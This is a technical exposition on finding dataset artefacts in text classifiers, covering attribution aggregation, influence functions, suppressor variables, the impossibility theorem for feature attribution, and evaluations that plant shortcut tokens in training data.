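Training a transformer 100 times takes a lot of computation. Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, changed the formula instead. They had 72,680 German applications for long-term care benefits and trained a clinical version of BERT to predict the overall level of need and the scores in six areas, such as mobility. They then looked for the phrases that contributed most to each prediction.

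Plain averaging put phrases that occurred only once at the top of the list. For self-care, the list from integrated gradients included "cooking recipes" and "pronounced delusions", each from a single application. Setting a minimum frequency did not help, because phrases that occurred exactly that many times then filled the top of the list. Averages over few occurrences vary the most, so some will be extremely high by chance.

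The alternative formula starts from a phrase's total positive score for an area instead of its average. It multiplies the total by a weight that is high when the phrase matters for one area and low when it matters equally for all of them:

weighted score = total × [1 − (*H* − *H*min) / (*H*max − *H*min)]

*H* is the entropy of the phrase, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each area's share of the phrase's total. Entropy is zero when one area has the whole total and highest when all areas have equal shares. *H*min and *H*max are the lowest and highest entropies among all phrases. The table shows the calculation for three phrases, with invented numbers and only two areas.

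| Phrase | Applications | Total, self-care | Total, mobility | Average, self-care | Weight | Weighted score, self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooking recipes | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| clothing | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 48 |
| restricted | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

In the real data, the top 20 phrases for each task from integrated gradients occurred once on average with plain averaging and 3,383 times with the weighted score. "Personal hygiene" and "clothing" replaced the cooking recipes. One of the researchers then checked whether each phrase belonged to its area:

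| Aggregation of integrated gradients | Correct area | Wrong area | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain average | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| weighted | 87% | 1% | 13% |

The weighted list makes more sense to a reader, but it may not describe the model any better. When Şerbetci and colleagues deleted words in the list's order, the model's output fell about as much as when they deleted words at random. The formula also favours frequent words. This helps an auditor find a widespread header, but a name that occurs in three texts would be far down the list.

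A single list for the whole dataset can also hide differences between kinds of text. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) made separate lists for different dialogue acts, such as questions and requests. These were better than one global list at identifying the words whose removal changed individual predictions. An auditor could make one list per source or per annotator.

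### Separating genuine words from suspects

Even a stable list of words mixes genuine signals with artefacts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, separate them by comparing two datasets for the same task. A genuine signal such as "great" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, while an artefact such as "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.

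The method applies one trained classifier to both datasets and calculates each word's average importance in each, using attention by default instead of integrated gradients. It then takes the logarithm of the importance and subtracts a penalty for rare words, λ / log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of occurrences. With λ = 4, a word that occurs once loses 5.8 and a word that occurs 1,000 times loses 0.6. Finally, it rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 in each dataset and subtracts one dataset's score for each word from the other's. The words with the largest differences are suspected artefacts.

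Some genuine words, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews, also matter in only one dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each suspected artefact with synonyms and measure the classifier's accuracy again. They continue to suspect the word only if accuracy changes noticeably. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Three crowd workers judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. Words that did not determine the sentiment counted as shortcuts. The table shows the share of shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

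| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After the synonym check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For film reviews, comparing datasets helped little, and the synonym check produced most of the gain. For kitchen products, brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" already filled the first list. Replacing attention with integrated gradients changed the final figures only slightly, to 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp.

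These percentages measure whether the words look irrelevant to people, so they are weak evidence of how much harm the words do. Wang and colleagues also masked the confirmed shortcuts and retrained the classifier. When trained on kitchen reviews and tested on film reviews, its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.8%, so the listed words explain only a small part of its difficulty with the new subject. The synonym check can also miss artefacts. A transformer that relies on "host" may treat "hosting" the same way, and "host" would then pass as genuine.

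The comparison assumes that at least one of the datasets lacks the artefact. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this is rarely true when the artefacts come from a shared annotation procedure. SNLI and MultiNLI share an annotation procedure, and negation signals contradiction in both. In MultiNLI, "never" multiplies the odds of contradiction by 2.86. An auditor who compared only these two datasets could conclude that negation is a genuine signal. A dataset built by a different procedure makes a better comparison, as the web pages did for the newsgroup classifier.

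Another approach, used in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), is to compare each token's nearest neighbours in the embedding space before and after fine-tuning. If "Spielberg" has moved close to words such as "great", the classifier has probably learned to treat the name as praise.

### Tracing predictions to training examples

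A list of words cannot show patterns in length, layout or word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava express such patterns as small programs that can check every text, but someone or something has to propose the pattern first. Highlighting does not help with HANS, because every word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, whichever words score highest.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, looked at the training data instead. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if the developers removed one training example and trained the model again. Doing this for every example would take thousands of training runs, so the method uses an approximation:

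influence of example *i* = ∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*i*)

∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, which determines the direction in which training on a text shifts them. The Hessian *H*, a matrix of second derivatives, corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The result is positive if the training example made the model more confident in its prediction and negative if it made the model less confident.

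The theory behind the approximation requires a loss with a single lowest point, and BERT's loss does not have one. Han and colleagues therefore tested the approximation by removing the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence on a prediction and retraining. Confidence fell by an average of 6.0% in sentiment analysis and 11.6% in NLI. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% in sentiment analysis and hardly changed it in NLI.

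One HANS pair has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training pairs were on unrelated topics, but their premises and hypotheses shared many words, as in "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". To measure this tendency, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's word overlap against its influence and fitted a quadratic curve. A large positive quadratic coefficient means that overlap is high among the pairs with the most positive and the most negative influence.

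| Test pairs | Coefficient for word overlap (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | 3.28 |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | 3.30 |
| ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 0.65 |

The coefficient is about five times as high for HANS as for ordinary pairs, which suggests that the model relies less on overlap in ordinary text. But it is just as high when the model predicts "non-entailment", which contradicts the overlap rule. The coefficient therefore shows that training pairs with high overlap affect the prediction, but not that the model follows the rule. Han and colleagues similarly call such a pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model exploited the artefact.

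### Influence functions or similarity search

Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to calculate the influence of 10,000 training examples on one test text. A much faster method is to search for the training texts whose embeddings are most similar to the test text's. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) estimated that influence functions over the top five layers of BERT would take about six days for the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, while similarity search would take about 0.2 seconds. Restricting influence functions to the model's last layer reduces their time to less than 20 seconds.

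To compare quality, they removed each method's 500 top-ranked training examples, retrained the model and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. They also took HANS pairs the model had wrongly labelled "entailment" and measured the word overlap in the top training pair for each. All the influence functions in the table use only the last layer. The normalised version stops training examples with very large gradients from dominating every list.

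| Method | Fall in probability, SST-2 | Fall in probability, MultiNLI | Word overlap in top pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| random choice | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| influence functions | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| normalised influence functions | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| similarity (Euclidean distance) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Similarity search matches influence functions on SST-2 and does worse on MultiNLI. For finding the overlap artefact, it is as good as normalised influence functions and clearly better than ordinary ones. But it has to use the classifier's own embeddings. With embeddings from a general sentence encoder, the overlap was 0.39, no better than random choice, because those embeddings contain no information about what the classifier has learned.

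Research on language models has not settled which method is better, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the published comparisons as conflicting. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared an influence method with BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. For a model with about a billion parameters, the two methods had only 11% of their top 100 documents in common. The influence method took about an hour on 16 graphics cards to score 100,000 documents for one prompt, and *DATE-LM* (2025) could not run it on models with eight billion parameters. Anders and colleagues suggest using the faster BM25 search to find candidates and the influence method to rank them.

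That order also makes sense for an audit, provided the first search uses the classifier's embeddings. Similarity alone does not show that a training text caused a prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses similarity search to link outputs to training data, but explicitly makes no claim that the linked data influenced the outputs.

### Highlighting words inside training examples

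An auditor with a list of influential training texts still has to work out what they have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, therefore score the words inside those texts, a method they call training-feature attribution. They first find the influential texts, using either normalised influence functions or similarity search. In one version, they then calculate how small changes to each token's embedding would change the text's influence, and give the highest scores to the tokens with the largest effects. In another, they train a logistic regression on word counts to separate the most influential texts from the least influential ones, and examine its weights.

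The method can find an artefact that the test text does not contain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) showed this with images by adding a red square to the training photographs of sheep. The resulting classifier mistook a sheep without the square for a cow. Highlighting parts of that test photograph could not reveal the square, but it stood out in the most influential training photographs. The same approach could help with text when a missing word determines the label, as in the sentences without "John".

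Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested their method on IMDB reviews that mention a numerical rating, such as "8/10". Replacing the rating with one from the opposite end of the scale changed 38% of their classifier's predictions, so it relied on ratings. They then measured how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words for a test review. The rate was 78% for integrated gradients on the test review alone, and between 48% and 99% for the combined methods, the best of which used similarity search and logistic regression. Because the results vary so much, an auditor who doesn't know the artefact in advance should try several versions.

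For word overlap, they checked whether the top-scoring word in an influential training pair appeared in both sentences. It did for up to 80.9% of HANS test pairs with similarity search, up to 39.5% with normalised influence functions, and 16.7% with random choice.

The method also revealed patterns that nobody had reported. In a dataset of offensive tweets, the top words included "@", "!" and "you". Masking "you" changed 13.6% of predictions in tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random word. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the most influential examples for a question often had the same sentence structure, such as "Is X the same as Y?". Changing these questions to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. The classifier plainly handles the meaning of these questions badly, although the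 structure is not strictly an artefact because it is not associated with either answer in the data.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing to find artefacts planted in IMDB reviews. The artefacts were neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns that indicated the label in the training set but not in the test set. For each task, the students saw explanations of ten misclassified reviews and could test the model on their own texts.

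| Explanation | Artefacts identified | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| integrated gradients on the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| influential training reviews with scored words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only the influential reviews mostly gave up early. Scoring the words made those reviews much more useful, although students still missed more than half of the artefacts. With nine participants, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance. The model had also misclassified every review the students saw, which gave them an advantage that an auditor may lack. According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the main limitation of their method is that it needs a validation set with such difficult examples.

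## What a high score does and does not imply

A word can rank near the top of the list even if it has no association with the label in the data. It may be a suppressor variable, which helps the classifier cancel noise in another feature. This can happen even in a linear classifier with perfect accuracy.

### A count that helps without predicting the label

Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative using two numbers. The first, *x₁*, is the number of praise words, and the second, *x₂*, is the number of function words such as "the" and "of". Zero stands for an average review, so a negative number means fewer of those words than usual. Long reviews contain more words of every kind. If *s* is the writer's opinion and *d* reflects the length of the review, then

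*x₁* = *s* + *d* and *x₂* = *d*

The table shows four kinds of review, which are equally common.

| Review | *s* | *d* | Praise words, *x₁* | Function words, *x₂* | *x₁* − *x₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, long | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| positive, short | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| negative, long | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| negative, short | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A classifier that uses only the praise count gets at most 75% of the reviews right, because a short positive review can have the same count as a long negative one. Using only the function-word count is no better than guessing. But subtracting the function-word count from the praise count recovers the opinion exactly, and a linear SVM trained on these reviews with *C* = 10 gives the praise count a weight of 1 and the function-word count a weight of −1. Function words get a weight as large in magnitude as praise words, although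 they are equally common in positive and negative reviews.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made this argument about brain scans in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a mental function originates. The weights of a classifier trained on scans do not show this, since a region can have a large weight simply because its signal helps subtract noise from another region's signal.

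### Activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues recommend converting the weights before interpreting them. A classifier is a backward model, which works back from the data to the label. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in each feature. To get from one to the other, the auditor multiplies the weight vector by the covariance matrix Σ of the features:

*a* = Σ*w*, or for a single feature, *aⱼ* = Cov(*xⱼ*, *w*·*x*)

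The result is the activation pattern. The full formula also divides by the variance of the classifier's output, which is the same for every feature and so does not affect the ranking.

In the review example, *s* and *d* are independent and each has a variance of 1. The praise count therefore has a variance of 2, the function-word count has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The pattern is

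- praise words: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- function words: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

so the suppressor disappears. The conversion works for any linear classifier. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, applies it to the weights of SVMs trained on connections between brain regions.

The conversion also changes the list for the ten newsgroup posts used earlier to illustrate word weights. The classifier in that example scores every atheism post 1 and every Christianity post −1.

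| Word | Weight | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| posting | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| host | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| atheist | 0 | 0.4 |
| people | 0 | 0 |
| church | −0.40 | −0.4 |
| nigel | −0.40 | −0.1 |

"Atheist" now ranks just below the header words, and "church" ranks well above "nigel". The header words stay at the top because they do correlate with the label in these posts. An activation pattern removes suppressors from the list but keeps artefacts, which the auditor still has to recognise.

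The pattern can also give a high value to a word that the classifier ignores. For example, "atheist" could have a high value even though deleting it from a post would not change the classifier's score. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) traces this to the formula for the pattern, which depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. Two classifiers with the same predictions therefore have the same pattern, even if one of them has no weight on half of the features. To examine this, the study used models that had to ignore large areas of an image because their weights there were forced to zero.

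### Class means as a second direction for ranking words

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another way to train a linear classifier, makes the link between patterns and labels especially simple. It assumes that the features have the same covariance matrix Σ within each class, and sets the weights to

*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ₊* − *μ₋*)

where *μ₊* and *μ₋* are the averages of the two classes. Multiplying by Σ cancels the inverse, so the activation pattern is the difference between the class means, *μ₊* − *μ₋*. If the auditor uses the covariance of all the texts together, the matrix is

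Σ + *p*(1 − *p*)(*μ₊* − *μ₋*)(*μ₊* − *μ₋*)ᵀ

where *p* is the share of positive texts. The extra term only multiplies the result by a constant, so the direction stays the same.

An auditor with text embeddings can therefore rank words by the dot product of their embeddings with *μ₊* − *μ₋*, as well as with the SVM's weight vector. If a word ranks high only with the weight vector, the reason may be that the classifier is cancelling noise. A word that ranks high only with *μ₊* − *μ₋* may be like "atheist", a clue that isn't necessary for the classification.

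The second list ranks words using the difference between class means, which involves no trained model. For an SVM, this difference only approximates the activation pattern, and by itself it is a statistic of the data, like PMI. The ranking also depends on the units of the embedding. Doubling one dimension for both texts and words halves that dimension's weight and leaves *w*·*e*(word) unchanged, but it quadruples the dimension's contribution to the class-mean ranking. Two such lists are comparable only if both use the same coordinates.

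### Suppressors in attribution scores

Attribution methods inherit the problem, because a linear model's gradient is its weight vector. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the formulas for a dozen or so methods. In their data, only the first of two features carries the signal, and both contain random noise with standard deviations *s₁* and *s₂* and a correlation of *c*. The weights of the best possible classifier have the ratio

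*w₂* / *w₁* = −*c* *s₁* / *s₂*

so the second feature gets a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated. Integrated gradients and LIME also give it a nonzero score, and so does SHAP, a popular way of approximating Shapley values. The activation pattern gives it zero, as do three other methods that take the correlations in the training data into account.

In the review example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scores praise words at 2 and function words at −1 for the long positive review. For the short positive review, it scores praise words at 0 and function words at 1. An auditor who saw only the second result would conclude that the classifier relies on how few function words a review contains.

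Deleting features does not expose the error. Accuracy in the example falls from 100% to 75% without the function-word count, so a deletion test would confirm that the count matters. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues show the same problem in two such tests, one that sets a feature's weight to zero and one that shuffles its values.

In one of their settings, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, partly because the suppressor varies less. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation reverses the order, giving about 0.35 for the suppressor and 0.62 for the informative feature. With only two features of this kind, the informative feature always has the larger standardised weight. Text classifiers have many more features, and the suppressor can then rank first even after standardising. Suppose ten praise words have separate counts, each equal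 to *s* + *d* plus some independent noise. The best weights are then 0.1 for every praise word and −1 for the function-word count. If *s*, *d* and each noise term have a variance of 1, the standardised weights are 0.17 and −1.

### A correction for non-linear models

A transformer has no single weight vector to convert. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply the conversion separately to each input. Their method, PatternLocal, has four steps:

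1. Approximate the model around one input with a linear model, using LIME or a similar method. Call its weights *w*.
2. Collect training examples and give more influence to those near the input.
3. Calculate the linear model's output, *ỹ* = *w*·*x*, for each of these examples.
4. Score each feature by its covariance with *ỹ*, divided by the variance of *ỹ* plus a small constant for stability.

Their example has two signals, *s₁* and *s₂*, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign. The model receives *x₁* = *s₁* + *d*, *x₂* = *s₂* − *d* and *x₃* = *d*, so *x₃* is a suppressor. The best classifier calculates (*x₁* − *x₃*)(*x₂* + *x₃*). For an input with *s₁* = 2 and *s₂* = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), which makes the suppressor look as important as *x₁*. PatternLocal gives scores in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.

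The formula gives the suppressor zero only if the neighbourhood is wide enough. Among examples very close to the input, the features hardly vary together, so the formula roughly returns the original weights, including the suppressor's nonzero weight.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested the method on artificial images of simple shapes in noise and on brain scans with artificial lesions. On the images, it consistently did better than the other methods tested. They did not test it on text, where it would be harder to apply because it needs features that mean the same thing in every example. The fifth token, for example, can be a different word in each review. Word counts would meet this condition but would lose the word order that a transformer uses. The method also needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

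### Reliance and association need different evidence

One reply is that the weights were right in the first place, because the review classifier does use the function-word count. Adding function words to the long positive review until *x₂* rises from 1 to 3 lowers the score from 1 to −1 and changes the predicted label to "negative". Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, accept that importance has two meanings here: influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the label. A weight measures the first, and an activation pattern measures the second.

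They argue that people who see a highlighted feature tend to assume the second meaning. In their medical example, a marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, so a model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees a large weight on sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. The review classifier's score equals *s*, so it is not associated with the function-word count. If a writer makes a review longer in the usual way, both counts rise together and the score stays the same. But if an editor inserts only "the" and "of", only the function-word count rises and the score falls. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier reacts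 to edited or unusual text has to consider the second kind of change, and for that purpose the classifier does rely on the function-word count. It would also make mistakes on reviews in note form, which contain few function words for their length.

The kind of evidence an auditor needs therefore depends on the purpose of the check:

| What the auditor wants to know | What to establish | Where to look |
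|---|---|---|
| Could a new model learn an artefact from this dataset? | association | word counts, class means |
| Would adding or removing this word change the classifier's output? | reliance | weights of a linear classifier; for a transformer, edited texts |
| Has this classifier learned an artefact? | both | words that rank high on both lists, then edited texts |
| Will the classifier cope with an unusual style of writing? | reliance, including on suppressors | weights, edited texts |

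A large weight on a suspicious word can have an innocent explanation. If a toxicity classifier gives a large weight to the name of a demographic group, it may have learned that comments with the name tend to be toxic, or the weight may be offsetting that of another word that is common in those comments. Counting how many comments with the name are labelled toxic helps to tell which. In either case, changing only the name changes the comment's score, which may be unacceptable.

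### GECOBench: sentences with known correct words

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested how well attribution methods find the words associated with the label in real sentences. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. The classifier has to identify the version. Only the changed words should indicate the label, because the rest of the sentence is the same in all three.

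In one dataset, the researchers changed every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the other, they changed only the words that refer to the subject, which gives "He touches the heart of his Aunt". The second task is harder because a classifier can no longer get the answer from "Aunt".

They trained different parts of BERT and trained a small transformer with one attention layer from scratch. The table shows accuracy on 966 test sentences per dataset.

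| Model | All gendered words changed | Subject words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT, new classification layer only | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT, new classification layer and new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT, new classification layer and fine-tuned embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT, the same with fine-tuned attention layers | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| small transformer trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

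To grade an explanation, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues scaled the scores in each sentence to add up to 1 and measured the share that fell on the correct words, which they call mass accuracy. If the first two of four words are correct and the scores are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1, the mass accuracy is 0.9. A method does not lose marks for missing the second correct word, since a model may need only one of them.

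Integrated gradients did best for every version of BERT on both datasets, and LIME and a variant of SHAP were also among the better methods. But most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder dataset. These scores depend on sentence length. In the seven-word example above, equal scores for all words would put 2/7 of the total, or 0.29, on "she" and "her".

No method matched a simple baseline that ignores the model and scores each word by the covariance between its TF-IDF value and the label. The comparison favours the baseline, because the benchmark defines the correct words by their association with the label, which is what the covariance measures. A method that explains the model should also reflect what the model learned from other data. If BERT associates "kitchen" with women because of its pretraining texts, a faithful method should highlight "kitchen", which will lower its score.

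The comparison between models suggests that this happens. Training the embeddings raised mass accuracy, even where the classifiers were about equally accurate. Almost all the methods did much better on the small transformer, which had no pretraining, and gradient times input came close to the covariance baseline. The researchers conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender associations that affect the explanations, although they also mention suppressors as a possible cause. The benchmark cannot distinguish a bad explanation from an accurate explanation of a biased model, because it establishes which words carry the signal but not which words each model relies on.

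### The impossibility theorem

An attribution score may not predict how the model responds to a change in the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the baseline. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

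The theorem has two premises:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside this range and follow a simple function with two straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Now suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution score whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling output in the worst case, and specificity is the same for a rising output. The theorem states that

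specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, so a user who relies on the score can do no better than guess. The same is true when the user tries to tell apart any other pair of behaviours, including whether or not the model responds to the feature at all.

The proof works because the score depends on the model's behaviour all the way to the baseline. The table shows three functions of one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. With only one feature, completeness means the score must equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0.

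| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| *x*/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 2*x* up to *x* = 1, then 3 − *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

The first function is Sundararajan and colleagues' saturated example. The feature's score of 1 correctly reflects how much it has raised the output, but does not show what would happen if the feature changed a little, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues ask. A score of zero does not show that the output doesn't depend on the feature, either.

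Replacing a word is a discrete change rather than a small continuous one, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. The two interchangeable header words discussed earlier show a similar gap between score and effect. Each scores 0.5, but deleting either one alone has no effect.

The theorem describes the worst case over all possible models, and the scores might be more reliable for trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple functions with one random coefficient, the score had the wrong sign in between a quarter and a half of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each network, they used attribution scores to guess whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output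 was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

None of these datasets contained text, and the image tests changed one pixel at a time, which rarely matters much. The results could be better for text classifiers, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The experiments still show that training a network on real data is not enough to make the scores reliable.

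The theorem still allows some inferences from scores. If the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, but not how far that response continues. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that a gradient at one point reveals essentially nothing about a model that could be any differentiable function. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. Gradients become informative once the user also knows that the model's slope and curvature are small, or that the explanation holds for a whole region around the input.

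The most dependable option is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing the input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect if only one feature can change. If ten features change together, it takes about 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. An auditor who already suspects a particular word therefore needs far fewer runs than one who has to search through every combination.

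## Tests with shortcuts planted in the training data

A low score in GECOBench could mean either a bad explanation or a biased model, because nobody knew which words BERT relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut, an artefact they add to the training data themselves. They then train a classifier and check that it relies on the shortcut. A good attribution method should give the planted tokens the highest scores.

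Many studies instead compare the scores with words that people have marked as important. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because a method can agree with people and still miss what the model uses. *LIME-LLM* (2026) makes such a comparison on SST-2, using the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. Integrated gradients gets 0.665, while LIME gets about 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from random scores. In tests with shortcuts planted in the same dataset, LIME does far better than integrated gradients, although those tests use different classifiers.

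### How to plant and verify a shortcut

The protocol that Bastings and colleagues designed has six steps:

1. Choose the kind of shortcut that the attribution method should find.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and label each copy according to the shortcut, whatever the text says.
3. Train one model on the original data plus the copies, and a second model of the same type on the original data alone.
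4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens of these texts with each attribution method.
6. Measure how close the shortcut tokens come to the top of each ranking.

They used SST-2, IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% are toxic. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: the token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
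- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens occur, and the one that comes first determines the label.

In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the two tokens are "zeroa" and "onea". The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" stays positive. Some ordinary texts also contain a special token alone and keep their original labels, so the model has to learn the combination. Ratings in film reviews are similar, since "3" means little without "out of 10".

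In step 4, every model trained with a shortcut labelled at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, while every model trained without one scored 50%. The ordinary words therefore did not help predict these labels, so the models trained with a shortcut must have relied on the planted tokens. On the original test sets, the shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points or less, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the fault.

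For step 6, precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* tokens that belong to the shortcut, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list an auditor has to read, on average, to find all the shortcut's tokens. If a method ranks the tokens of a two-token shortcut first and thirteenth, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 13. If it ranks them first and third, the precision is still 0.5 but the rank is 3, and an auditor would probably notice both tokens.

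### Gradient length, LIME and integrated gradients on BERT

The table shows precision for BERT. Gradient length is the L2 norm of a token's gradient vector. LIME used 3,000 altered versions of each text, with removed words replaced by an "unknown" token. All the integrated gradients results are for the logit and use 1,000 points.

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, ordered | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, ordered |
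|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

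The simplest method performs best in almost every test. In SST-2 sentences where a single planted token determines the label, integrated gradients misses that token 29% of the time with a mask baseline and 71% of the time with a zero baseline.

An easy test with single tokens is not enough to choose a baseline. The padding baseline is the best of the three for a single token in SST-2 but the worst for ordered pairs, where its precision is 0.14, close to the 0.10 of a random ranking.

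Increasing the number of points from 100 to 1,000 did not help much. It changed the precision of the logit versions by 0.02 at most. For the probability with a mask baseline, it raised precision on the token in context in SST-2 from 0.37 to 0.48, still below the 0.58 for the logit.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This is probably because the line from zero to the text only rescales each embedding, and BERT's layer normalisation largely undoes that rescaling. Averaging a thousand gradients would then give about the same ranking as using one.

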